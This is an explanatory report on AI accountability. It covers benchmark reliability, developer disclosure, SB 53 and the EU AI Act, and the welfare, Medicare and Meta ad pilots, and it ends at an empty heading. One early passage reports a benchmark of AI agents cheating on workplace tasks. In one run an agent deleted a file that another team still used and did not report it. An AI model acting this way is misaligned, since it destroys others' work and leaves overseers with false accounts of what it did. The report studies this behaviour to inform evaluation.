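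Even an uncontaminated score would not show how useful the code is. In 2026 METR asked maintainers of some of these projects to review AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them. They care whether code is readable and fits the rest of the project, which the tests do not check. At that rate, a score of 80% would mean that only about 40% of the tasks produced a change the project would accept.

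Readers seldom have a second result to compare with the developer's. In the collection of published results described earlier, Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of model and benchmark combinations had a score from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5%, the researchers' threshold, in about half of cases. Some of these differences come from the settings, such as how the tester words the question or how many attempts the model gets. Among the results the team could pair, outside testers reported their settings 16.6% of the time and developers never did.

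An outsider who finds a mistake in a developer's test results may not know where to report it. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (*EvalCards*, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report these results and identified the lack of ways to challenge them as one of the main gaps. They propose that every report link to a form for objections, name the team that must answer and give a deadline. Someone else would still have to penalize a bad answer.

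Testers can reduce contamination by keeping their questions private. Dave and colleagues simulated the effects of this secrecy in a market of developers, buyers and regulators. Secrecy narrowed the gap between a model's score and its users' satisfaction on most benchmarks, but widened it on a few because hidden scoring rules can also reward abilities that users do not need. The team treats this as a hypothesis to investigate, since real companies may behave differently.

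### Gray Swan's public tracker

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, including tests of whether users can trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. The company writes the tests, keeps the questions private and runs them on each new release. The tracker started with reports on 78 models.

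*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision, cheat on ordinary work. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, with five runs of each variant. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

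OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon did fairly well, at 8.0%, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst, at 62.8%. A buyer who judged a model by the company that made it could therefore be badly wrong.

The differences at the top are harder to interpret because each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs in one scenario, and never in the others, would score 20% ÷ 25 = 0.8%. A company whose work resembled that scenario would have much more reason to worry than the average suggests. Pooling Pymetrics's impact ratios across employers obscured gaps at individual employers in the same way.

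Gray Swan's tracker avoids two weaknesses of most system cards, since the developer does not run the tests and Gray Swan repeats them for new models. But outsiders cannot check the quality of the private questions. Gray Swan also sells testing services to AI developers, including some that it ranks. A developer with a bad result does not have to respond, although a large customer might insist on an explanation before buying.

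### How much developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 40 in December 2025.

| Company | Score in December 2025 |
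|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

The researchers changed the questions and the list of companies between editions, so part of the fall may come from a stricter test, but part is probably real. Meta, for example, dropped from 60 to 31 and published no technical report for its main 2025 model. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers, though IBM does not compete at the frontier and may have fewer secrets to protect.

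A different scoring system can reverse a company's ranking. For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) had three language models grade public documents, and gave 45% of the marks for severe risks and safety tests. They report that xAI scored about 80%, as did Microsoft and Anthropic. The Stanford index covers much that the Atlas leaves out, including how a company obtained its data and who uses its models. In the Atlas, a detailed account of a test also earns full marks, whatever the result.

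The Atlas identifies subjects that developers tend to avoid. Across 50 models, developers lost the most marks on tests of deception, invented facts and child safety. The team also found 947 different section headings in 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents of five frontier models. Usage information alone appeared under 97 headings, which makes comparing models slow for a regulator.

### What California and the European Union require

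California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

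| | SB 53 | AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main safety duties | Those with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Documents | A safety framework, a report with each new or substantially modified model, and summaries of the risks from internal use | A safety framework and a report on each model |
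| Who receives them | The public, except that the summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office, with public summaries where these help to assess or reduce risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. The European Commission can fine a developer that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. For a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million in Europe and $1 million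 per violation in California.

These laws would make it harder to repeat the releases of spring 2025. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report by the time it deploys the model, and calling the model "experimental" does not by itself exempt it. The computing power used to train a model determines whether it counts as a frontier model, so a company cannot just declare that it isn't one, although outsiders often have to guess how much was used. The code of practice also requires a report by the time of release, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

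SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes the promises in them legally binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without certain safeguards that its framework called for once a model became highly capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods. Companies have a reason to write vaguer frameworks if a precise promise can lead to a fine.

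Neither law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. California can penalise a missing or false report, but SB 53 sets no level of risk above which a company must not release a model. The European Commission can go further, and since August 2026 has been able to order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Amodei wants American legislation to go further than SB 53, with compulsory testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

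## Two government pilots: Amsterdam's welfare screening and Medicare's prior authorisation

California and the European Union now require documents from AI developers, but governments also use AI themselves, often starting with a pilot. A pilot can show how a system treats real people before many of them depend on it, but this protects people only if officials are willing to stop when the results are bad. London's police tried live facial recognition ten times without a clear plan for measuring whether it helped them, and then adopted it. Amsterdam, however, abandoned a model for screening welfare applications in 2023 after a three-month pilot. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people, began a six-year pilot of AI-assisted approval for medical procedures in January 2026. That pilot is still running, although hospitals and doctors have reported long delays.

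### The purpose of Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can refer it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced, and payments can be late in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's account of joint reporting by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

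In 2019 Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworkers' first screening. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* lists the aims in the city's internal documents: to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than the caseworkers. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

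Officials had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after authorities who had used an algorithm to create risk profiles wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Smart Check's designers therefore left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes such as postcodes. The model used 15 other characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which mostly adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff could see what had raised a person's score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

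The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had judged some groups unfairly, the model could learn to do the same. The data also heavily overrepresented suspicious cases. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on welfare.

### Choosing a measure of fairness

Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and the city had to pick one. It chose the false positive share:

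false positive share = people in a group wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants in the group

The city reasoned that unjustified investigations harm the people investigated, so each group should bear an equal share of them. Lighthouse Reports calculated each group's share and three other measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
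| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged (the city's measure) | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of applicants with sound applications who were flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. Measures can conflict like this when the share of applications that merit investigation differs between groups. The figures imply that staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and about 47% of the Dutch ones in these data to merit investigation.

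A simpler example shows why the city could not satisfy every definition of fairness. A model that wrongly flags ten of 100 applicants in each of two groups is fair by the city's measure. But if it also rightly flags 30 people in the first group and ten in the second, a quarter of the flagged people in the first group were wrongly flagged, compared with half in the second. Settling on one measure early at least made it harder for the city to switch later to whichever measure gave the best result.

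### The first version and the correction

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

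The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce such a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. Among the past cases that merited investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. Among the cases that did not merit investigation, they did the reverse. This weakened the link the model could learn between characteristics common among non-Western applicants and a suspicious application.

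This worked on the older applications. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in the city's tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in a letter that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes.

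### The objections of welfare recipients

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the consulting firm Deloitte and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission, and all three approved the welfare screening. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, which did not approve it.

City staff first presented the plan to the committee in autumn 2021. They cut the number of characteristics and dropped age in response to its comments, but the committee remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

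Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the committee would never have agreed because the group had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may be right, but the argument about proportion does not depend on emotion. The committee's opposition was also not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study of benefit recipients in which even a right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly and did not overcome their basic objection to it.

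The committee could only advise, and the city went ahead. The elected city council had little more influence at this stage. After years of work on the model, officials told council members about the pilot in March 2023, the month they had originally planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model, and this time the people it flagged could be investigated. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer. It was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

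The first of these failures was partly due to the model's settings. A model trained on data in which half the cases are suspicious will flag too many people when few cases are. Suppose a model flags 80% of applications with problems and 20% of sound ones. If 50 of 100 applications have problems, it flags 40 correctly and 10 wrongly. If only 10 do, it flags 8 correctly and 18 wrongly. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of investigations by raising the threshold for flagging an application.

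The bias was harder to explain because it had changed direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality, but it cannot by itself explain the change for women, since the reweighted model had still wrongly flagged more men when the city tried it on older applications. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, or the gap may have been partly chance. For example, if the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 120 men and 146 women, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 12.

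The comparison with caseworkers is also weaker than it should be. According to the Pulitzer Center's account, a person reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports' technical account, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, the city could compare the model's bias only with the caseworkers' earlier record.

### The decision to stop

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. But they could not "definitely" say that it did not discriminate, in de Koning's words, and they were uncomfortable about continuing while it affected real people. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for the city's social policy, told the city council in late November 2023 that the pilot was over. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.)

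The city had named two criteria for success beforehand, fair treatment and better detection than caseworkers achieved, and the team knew that bias it could not correct would end the project. However, the published accounts give no numerical pass mark. Nobody seems to have decided in advance whether a 5% gap between men and women would be acceptable, or how many applications the city needed before it could trust the result. The aims were still clear enough to show that the model had failed, because it was meant to reduce investigations and it increased them.

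The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's contract. The projected savings would have covered that within three months, so by its own figures the city had a financial reason to keep trying. Groot Wassink later said it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised it. As Bovens would expect, the official foresaw hard questions from a forum, the city council, and acted before the council could ask them.

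Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, who were biased against the same groups as the model was in the pilot, so the decision helped women and Dutch applicants less than it might appear. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

### How Medicare's pilot works

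Private insurers in the United States often require prior authorisation, meaning that they pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval first. Traditional Medicare seldom does. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, is testing wider use of prior authorisation in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington through a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The pilot covers 13 kinds of service, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. CMS is part of the department that is repealing the model card rule for health-record software.

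One technology company handles the requests in each state. A doctor submits the patient's records, and the company uses AI to check them against Medicare's existing coverage rules. Software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician must review every refusal. The company is supposed to answer within 72 hours. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit as often as necessary and discuss the case with one of the company's clinicians. Doctors can also skip the request, treat the patient and let the company review the bill before Medicare pays, but they then risk not being paid.

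The companies earn money when Medicare does not pay. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* sets out the calculation for a refused request, which is roughly

payment = average regional cost of the service × the company's payment rate × quality adjustment

CMS also applies a discount because its ordinary contractors would have caught some of the waste anyway, as it explained in its June 2025 request for applications. The companies can receive up to 20% of the savings, according to the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Without the discount, refusing a $10,000 procedure could earn a company $2,000.

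The company earns nothing if the doctor later resubmits successfully or wins an appeal. But if a patient gives up after a wrongful refusal, the company earns as much as it does for refusing a request that really broke the rules, so the pilot depends on audits to tell the two apart.

CMS uses accuracy audits and response times to calculate a quality score that can reduce a company's pay. A guide in the records EFF obtained shows that a low score cuts pay by only 5–10%. Suppose a company earns $1,000 per refusal and refuses 1,000 requests, earning $1 million. If it wrongly refuses another 200 and nobody challenges those refusals, it earns $1.2 million. A 10% penalty leaves $1.08 million, so the company still gains $80,000, less the cost of the extra reviews. CMS can also withhold payment or expel a company, and those threats probably matter more than the quality score.

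### What Medicare measures

CMS planned to measure how well the companies handle requests, including their speed, how often they refuse, and what happens to resubmissions and appeals. It also planned to survey doctors and patients and count some of their answers towards the quality score. Finally, it planned to monitor patients' health through outcomes such as emergency visits, unplanned hospital stays and deaths, and through signs that the original problem persists, such as new painkiller prescriptions.

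CMS understandably considered it infeasible to measure the quality of care separately for each service, but broad outcomes can easily miss the most likely harm. Someone who waits seven weeks in pain for an injection may never visit an emergency department, and would then look the same in most of these figures as someone treated promptly. The painkiller figures are more likely to show this harm, though they will also miss patients who endure the pain without painkillers.

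### What the released records show

In January 2026, EFF asked CMS for its records on the pilot, and it sued in March after getting none. It published about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen and Guariglia (2026) report in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* that it published more than 800 others in October.

The earlier batch shows that CMS started the pilot before the companies were ready. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, warned that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept to the date, and Innovaccer replied that it would approve every request automatically until the software worked, because that was "the only path available". If it did, the early figures from Ohio would not show how well AI identifies waste.

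Other companies struggled to answer requests at all, and one request waited 83 days. Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate is a reason to check the refusals, but it doesn't prove error, because CMS chose services it suspected were wasteful.

The October records include demands for information or corrective plans that CMS sent to four of the six companies, as EFF lists them. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters:

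| Company and state | Date of letter (2026) | What CMS had found |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | 20 February | Online portal still not working after an extension to 5 February |
| Zyter, Arizona | 27 February | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients |
| Virtix, Washington | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of refusal |

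CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold the company's pay. According to EFF's September summary, however, the company that had to submit such a plan was Virtix. Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had fixed most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults that it said had not affected its clinical reviews.

In these letters CMS acted as a forum towards the companies. It asked questions, judged the answers and threatened a consequence, all within three months of the launch. But it did this privately, and patients and doctors learned of the letters only because EFF had sued. The letters mostly concern late and missing decisions, and contain little about whether the decisions were right. EFF had asked for any tests of the companies' software for accuracy, bias or invented facts, but its list of the records released so far includes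 none.

Outsiders cannot be sure how much the AI matters or who decides, which makes the pilot a fairly clear example of Bovens's problem of many hands. Think Global Health quotes an engineer as saying that CMS employees make the final decisions and that the technology plays little or no role. But GAO, Congress's audit office, found in May 2026 that the pilot effectively transfers authority over some payments to the companies. When Think Global Health asked the companies, two referred it to CMS.

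### Approval rates in Texas

The best-known figures on the pilot come from Texas. EFF's complaint took them from the Washington Post, months before CMS released any records. Officials said that 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a person had reviewed them. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* identifies the reviewers as physicians at Cohere Health, the company that handles requests in Texas.

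Of every 100 requests, 62 were approved at once, 22 were approved after review and 16 were refused. Reviewers therefore approved 58% of the 38 requests not approved at first. EFF takes this as a sign that the AI refuses too much. But CMS does not allow software to refuse a request by itself, so the 38 may have been requests that the software could not approve and passed to a physician, as it should. If so, human review worked, but 22 patients who qualified all along had to wait for approval. An auditor would have to read the patients' records to judge the 16 refusals.

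EFF also compares the 84% with an approval rate of more than 92% in Medicare Advantage, the part of Medicare that private insurers run. Those insurers require approval for a much wider range of services, so it is unsurprising that the rate is lower for services CMS chose because it suspected waste.

Humata Health handles Oklahoma's requests. Its head, Jeremy Friese, told KFF Health News that there is an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval (*Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). The percentage excludes requests that Humata thinks lack support, so the company could refuse any number of them, rightly or wrongly, without lowering it.

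### Medicare's defence

CMS argues in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the pilot protects patients as well as money. Some doctors bill Medicare for expensive procedures that do not help, and an unnecessary operation can cause pain, bleeding or infection. The coverage rules have not changed, so a patient who qualified for a treatment in 2025 should still qualify. The pilot excludes emergencies, and a doctor can ask for a decision within two days if waiting would endanger the patient.

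CMS also argues that the payment rules discourage wrongful refusals. A company gets paid at most once for a patient and service within 120 days, however often the doctor resubmits, and bears the cost of each new review. It loses the payment if the patient wins an appeal.

The argument about waste is sound but limited, and CMS is entitled to test a way of reducing waste. The safeguards are less convincing because most of them depend on a doctor or patient persisting after a refusal. An overworked practice may not resubmit, and a patient in pain may choose another treatment. In those cases only CMS's audits protect the patient. The simplest way for CMS to answer critics would be to publish how often the auditors disagree with a company's refusals.

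### Section 1115A of the Social Security Act

Amsterdam could end its pilot by a political decision. Medicare's pilots operate under section 1115A of the Social Security Act, which Congress passed in 2010 so that officials could test new ways of paying for care without a new law for each. The Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees CMS, can waive many of Medicare's rules for a test.

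In return, the Secretary must evaluate every pilot and publish the results. The evaluation has to cover the quality of care, including outcomes for patients, and changes in spending. The Secretary may then expand the pilot, even to the whole country, if three conditions hold:

- The Secretary expects expansion to reduce spending without reducing quality, or to improve quality without increasing spending.
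- Medicare's chief actuary certifies that expansion would not increase net spending.
- The Secretary finds that expansion would not deny or limit coverage or benefits.

Once a test has begun, the statute also requires the Secretary to end or change it unless the Secretary expects it to save money without harming quality, improve quality at no extra cost, or improve quality while saving money. The actuary must certify the expected effect on spending.

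A pilot of prior authorisation can pass these tests. The Federal Register (2025) notice for WISeR cites the evaluation of an earlier pilot, which covered patients who regularly travel to treatment by ambulance. The evaluation found no sign that deaths had increased, although Medicare had refused some requests. CMS later extended that scheme nationwide. However, the scheme used Medicare's regular contractors, who are paid for the cost of their reviews and not for refusals.

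The law gives officials wide discretion. It does not define how much delay or wrongful refusal counts as lower quality, and it sets no date by which the Secretary must decide that a pilot has failed. An official who sees bad results can change the pilot instead of ending it. The evaluation must appear "in a timely fashion", which could mean years. The law also bars courts from reviewing which pilots officials choose, how they design them, and whether they end or expand them.

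A pilot can also expand before it passes. CMS has reserved the right to add companies, regions and services to WISeR in later years of the test. A planning document from June 2025, six months before the first request, listed cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Patients need some of these far more urgently than the services CMS chose for the first year.

### Who had to act on a bad result

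In Amsterdam, either bias that the team could not correct or a failure to improve on caseworkers would have stopped the project, and the pilot produced both. No law compelled Groot Wassink to act on these results, but the decision to end or continue the pilot was identifiably his, and he had to defend it in public before an elected council. He also had little to lose by stopping, since no company's income depended on Smart Check.

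For WISeR, the statute specifies who must act but not what result would require action. The spending half of the test is likely to be easy to pass, because every refusal that stands reduces spending on the services the pilot covers, whether the refused operation was useless or necessary. The outcome therefore depends on quality, which is harder to measure, and the Secretary judges it. The performance section of CMS's request for applications lists many things to monitor but no rate of wrongful refusals at which CMS would end the pilot. It does set a numerical standard for doctors, who can get an exemption if Medicare's reviewers approve 90% of their requests.

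Congress can end the WISeR pilot without waiting for an evaluation, and has come close. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have barred federal spending on WISeR, but it stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. The temporary law that now funds the government expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to cut off the pilot's money before its evaluation can decide its future.

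### People inside a pilot

People in a pilot receive real decisions, although the word "pilot" suggests that little is at stake yet. Amsterdam recognised the stakes in its first trial, when investigators rechecked flagged applications without affecting the applicants. In the live pilot, a wrong flag could lead to an investigation and a late payment for someone with little money.

Medicare patients had no such trial period. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two. A report from the office of Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who opposes the pilot, describes a man whose back pain kept him from driving or leaving the house. The company refused his injection on 4 March and his doctor appealed. Approval came on 30 March, more than seven weeks after the first request, and after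 the injection he could walk again. One case cannot show how common such delays are, but doctors' comments in EFF's records describe similar waits in Ohio and patients in tears at the bedside.

CMS could have avoided some of this by first running the software silently for a few months on requests or bills that its ordinary contractors were handling, and comparing the results. That would have tested the AI's accuracy and exposed unfinished software at no risk to patients. CMS would still have needed a live phase to learn how doctors respond to refusals and how many patients give up, but it could have waited to start that phase in each state until the company's portal worked and its decisions arrived within 72 hours.

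## Meta's housing-advertising settlement: a bias metric enforced by a court

A 2022 settlement between the US government and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, limited how much the audience for a housing ad could differ, by sex and race, from the people the advertiser had asked to reach. It set percentages and dates for these limits, and a federal court could enforce them until June 2026. The law that governs Medicare's pilot, by contrast, does not define how much delay or wrongful refusal is too much. Meta met the targets, and outside researchers found that the racial gap narrowed, but in their experiment ads also reached about 10% fewer people for the same money.

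### How housing ads reached skewed audiences

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, but Meta's software selects which of those people see it. The software favours users it predicts will respond, which can skew the audience even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

*Discrimination through optimization* (2019), by Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, tested this with ads for homes to rent or buy in North Carolina, using wording and pictures that implied different prices. Some ads reached audiences that were more than 72% Black, while others reached audiences that were only 51% Black. Competition between advertisers can make one group more expensive to reach, but the audiences should still have been similar if the software had ignored the content of the ads. The researchers could not tell which features of the ads caused the difference, or how Meta delivered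 housing ads in general. Some advertisers told ProPublica they were surprised to learn that they could not reach a diverse audience even if they tried.

By the time the study appeared, the Department of Housing and Urban Development had filed a complaint against Facebook, in August 2018, and formally charged it with discrimination, in March 2019. Facebook also settled a separate case with civil rights groups that March and restricted the options for targeting housing ads. According to Claims Journal (2022), the Justice Department said this earlier settlement did not address how machine learning delivered the ads.

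In June 2022 the U.S. Justice Department sued Meta and filed a settlement the same day. The complaint alleged that Meta intentionally discriminated by designing algorithms that relied on protected characteristics, and that the algorithms affected different groups unequally. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what the settlement calls a Variance Reduction System.

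### How the system narrows the gap

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) compares two audiences for a housing ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who sees the housing ad. Meta counts impressions (each time it shows someone an ad), so people who see more ads count for more in both audiences.

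Suppose a landlord's targeting fits 600 women and 400 men. In the past month each woman saw 100 ads and each man saw 150, so each sex accounts for 60,000 impressions and the eligible audience counts as half female. The system then checks who is seeing the landlord's ad. Of the first 1,000 impressions, 650 go to women and 350 to men. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the eligible and actual shares:

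variance = ½ × (|0.50 − 0.65| + |0.50 − 0.35|) = 0.15

This means 15% of the impressions would have to move from women to men for the shares to match. The calculation for race is the same but uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. Users report their sex in their profiles. Meta estimates their race from surname and postcode, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

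To narrow the gap, the system changes what Meta bids for the landlord. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction and calculates a value for each competing ad:

value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Suppose the bid is 10, the quality score is 0.05, and Meta expects a response from 2% of women and 1.5% of men. The landlord's ad is then worth 0.25 for a woman and 0.20 for a man, so it would beat a rival ad worth 0.22 for the woman's impression but lose the man's. If the system multiplies the bid for the man by 1.2, the landlord's ad is worth 12 × 0.015 + 0.05 = 0.23, and it wins. If, with such changes, 400 of the next 1,000 impressions go to women, women will account for 1,050 of 2,000 impressions,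 or 52.5%, and the variance will have fallen to 2.5%.

The software that adjusts the bids uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the user's data to predict whether a higher or lower bid would narrow the gap. It does not receive any user's sex or race. Advertisers cannot see the bid adjustments or what they cost.

The system corrects only the skew that arises after targeting. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly white suburb, the eligible audience will be mostly white, and the variance will be zero if the actual audience has the same mix.

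### Targets, reports and a judge

The two sides signed the settlement before agreeing on numerical targets. If they had not agreed by the end of 2022, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have resumed its lawsuit. They agreed after a short extension, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent the targets to the judge in January 2023. Each target is the share of housing ads whose variance must stay within a limit. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which were the vast majority, and adds the results from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

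| Variance limit | Target, April 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target, December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A second, slightly lower set of targets covered all ads with at least 300 impressions, and Meta exceeded those too. Guidehouse had already confirmed that Meta met the final targets in the last four months of 2023.

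The targets still allowed many skewed ads. In the 2024 results, about one large ad in seven had a racial variance above 10%. The targets also stopped rising after December 2023, although the agreement had two and a half years left and Meta was soon beating them by several percentage points. The letter to the judge does not give the share of ads that were within the limits before the system existed, so readers cannot tell from it how much Meta had to improve.

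Meta had to report to the government and the reviewer every four months. If it missed a target, it had to explain the likely cause and how it would respond. After two failures in a row, the government could begin a formal dispute, allow at least 60 days for talks, and then ask the judge for any remedy the law allows. Meta could therefore have missed its targets for about ten months before facing a judge, but a court could eventually order it to act, unlike employers that publish a poor impact ratio under New York City's hiring law.

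Meta also had to submit each new targeting option for housing ads to the government 30 days before introducing it. If the government objected, Meta could not introduce the option without the court's approval.

### How much the reviewer could verify

Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid its fees, but the Justice Department had to consent, and the judge would have chosen the reviewer if the two sides had disagreed. The settlement excluded any firm that either side had already hired for the case. These rules gave the reviewer more independence than auditors have in New York, where a vendor can choose its own auditor.

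Guidehouse recalculated the variance of every housing ad from totals that Meta supplied, and its results matched Meta's exactly. This check would have exposed an error in Meta's arithmetic but not false or incomplete totals. The firm had no data on individual users, so it tested Meta's methods on artificial data. It found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group, that some samples of the eligible audience were too small, and that Meta had left some impressions out of the calculation. The firm concluded that Meta's choices were reasonable and that the problems with samples and impressions were too small to have hidden a missed target.

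Imana and colleagues point out that the reviewer ran no test ads and received no information about costs. Test ads would have given it evidence that did not come from Meta.

### The outside experiment

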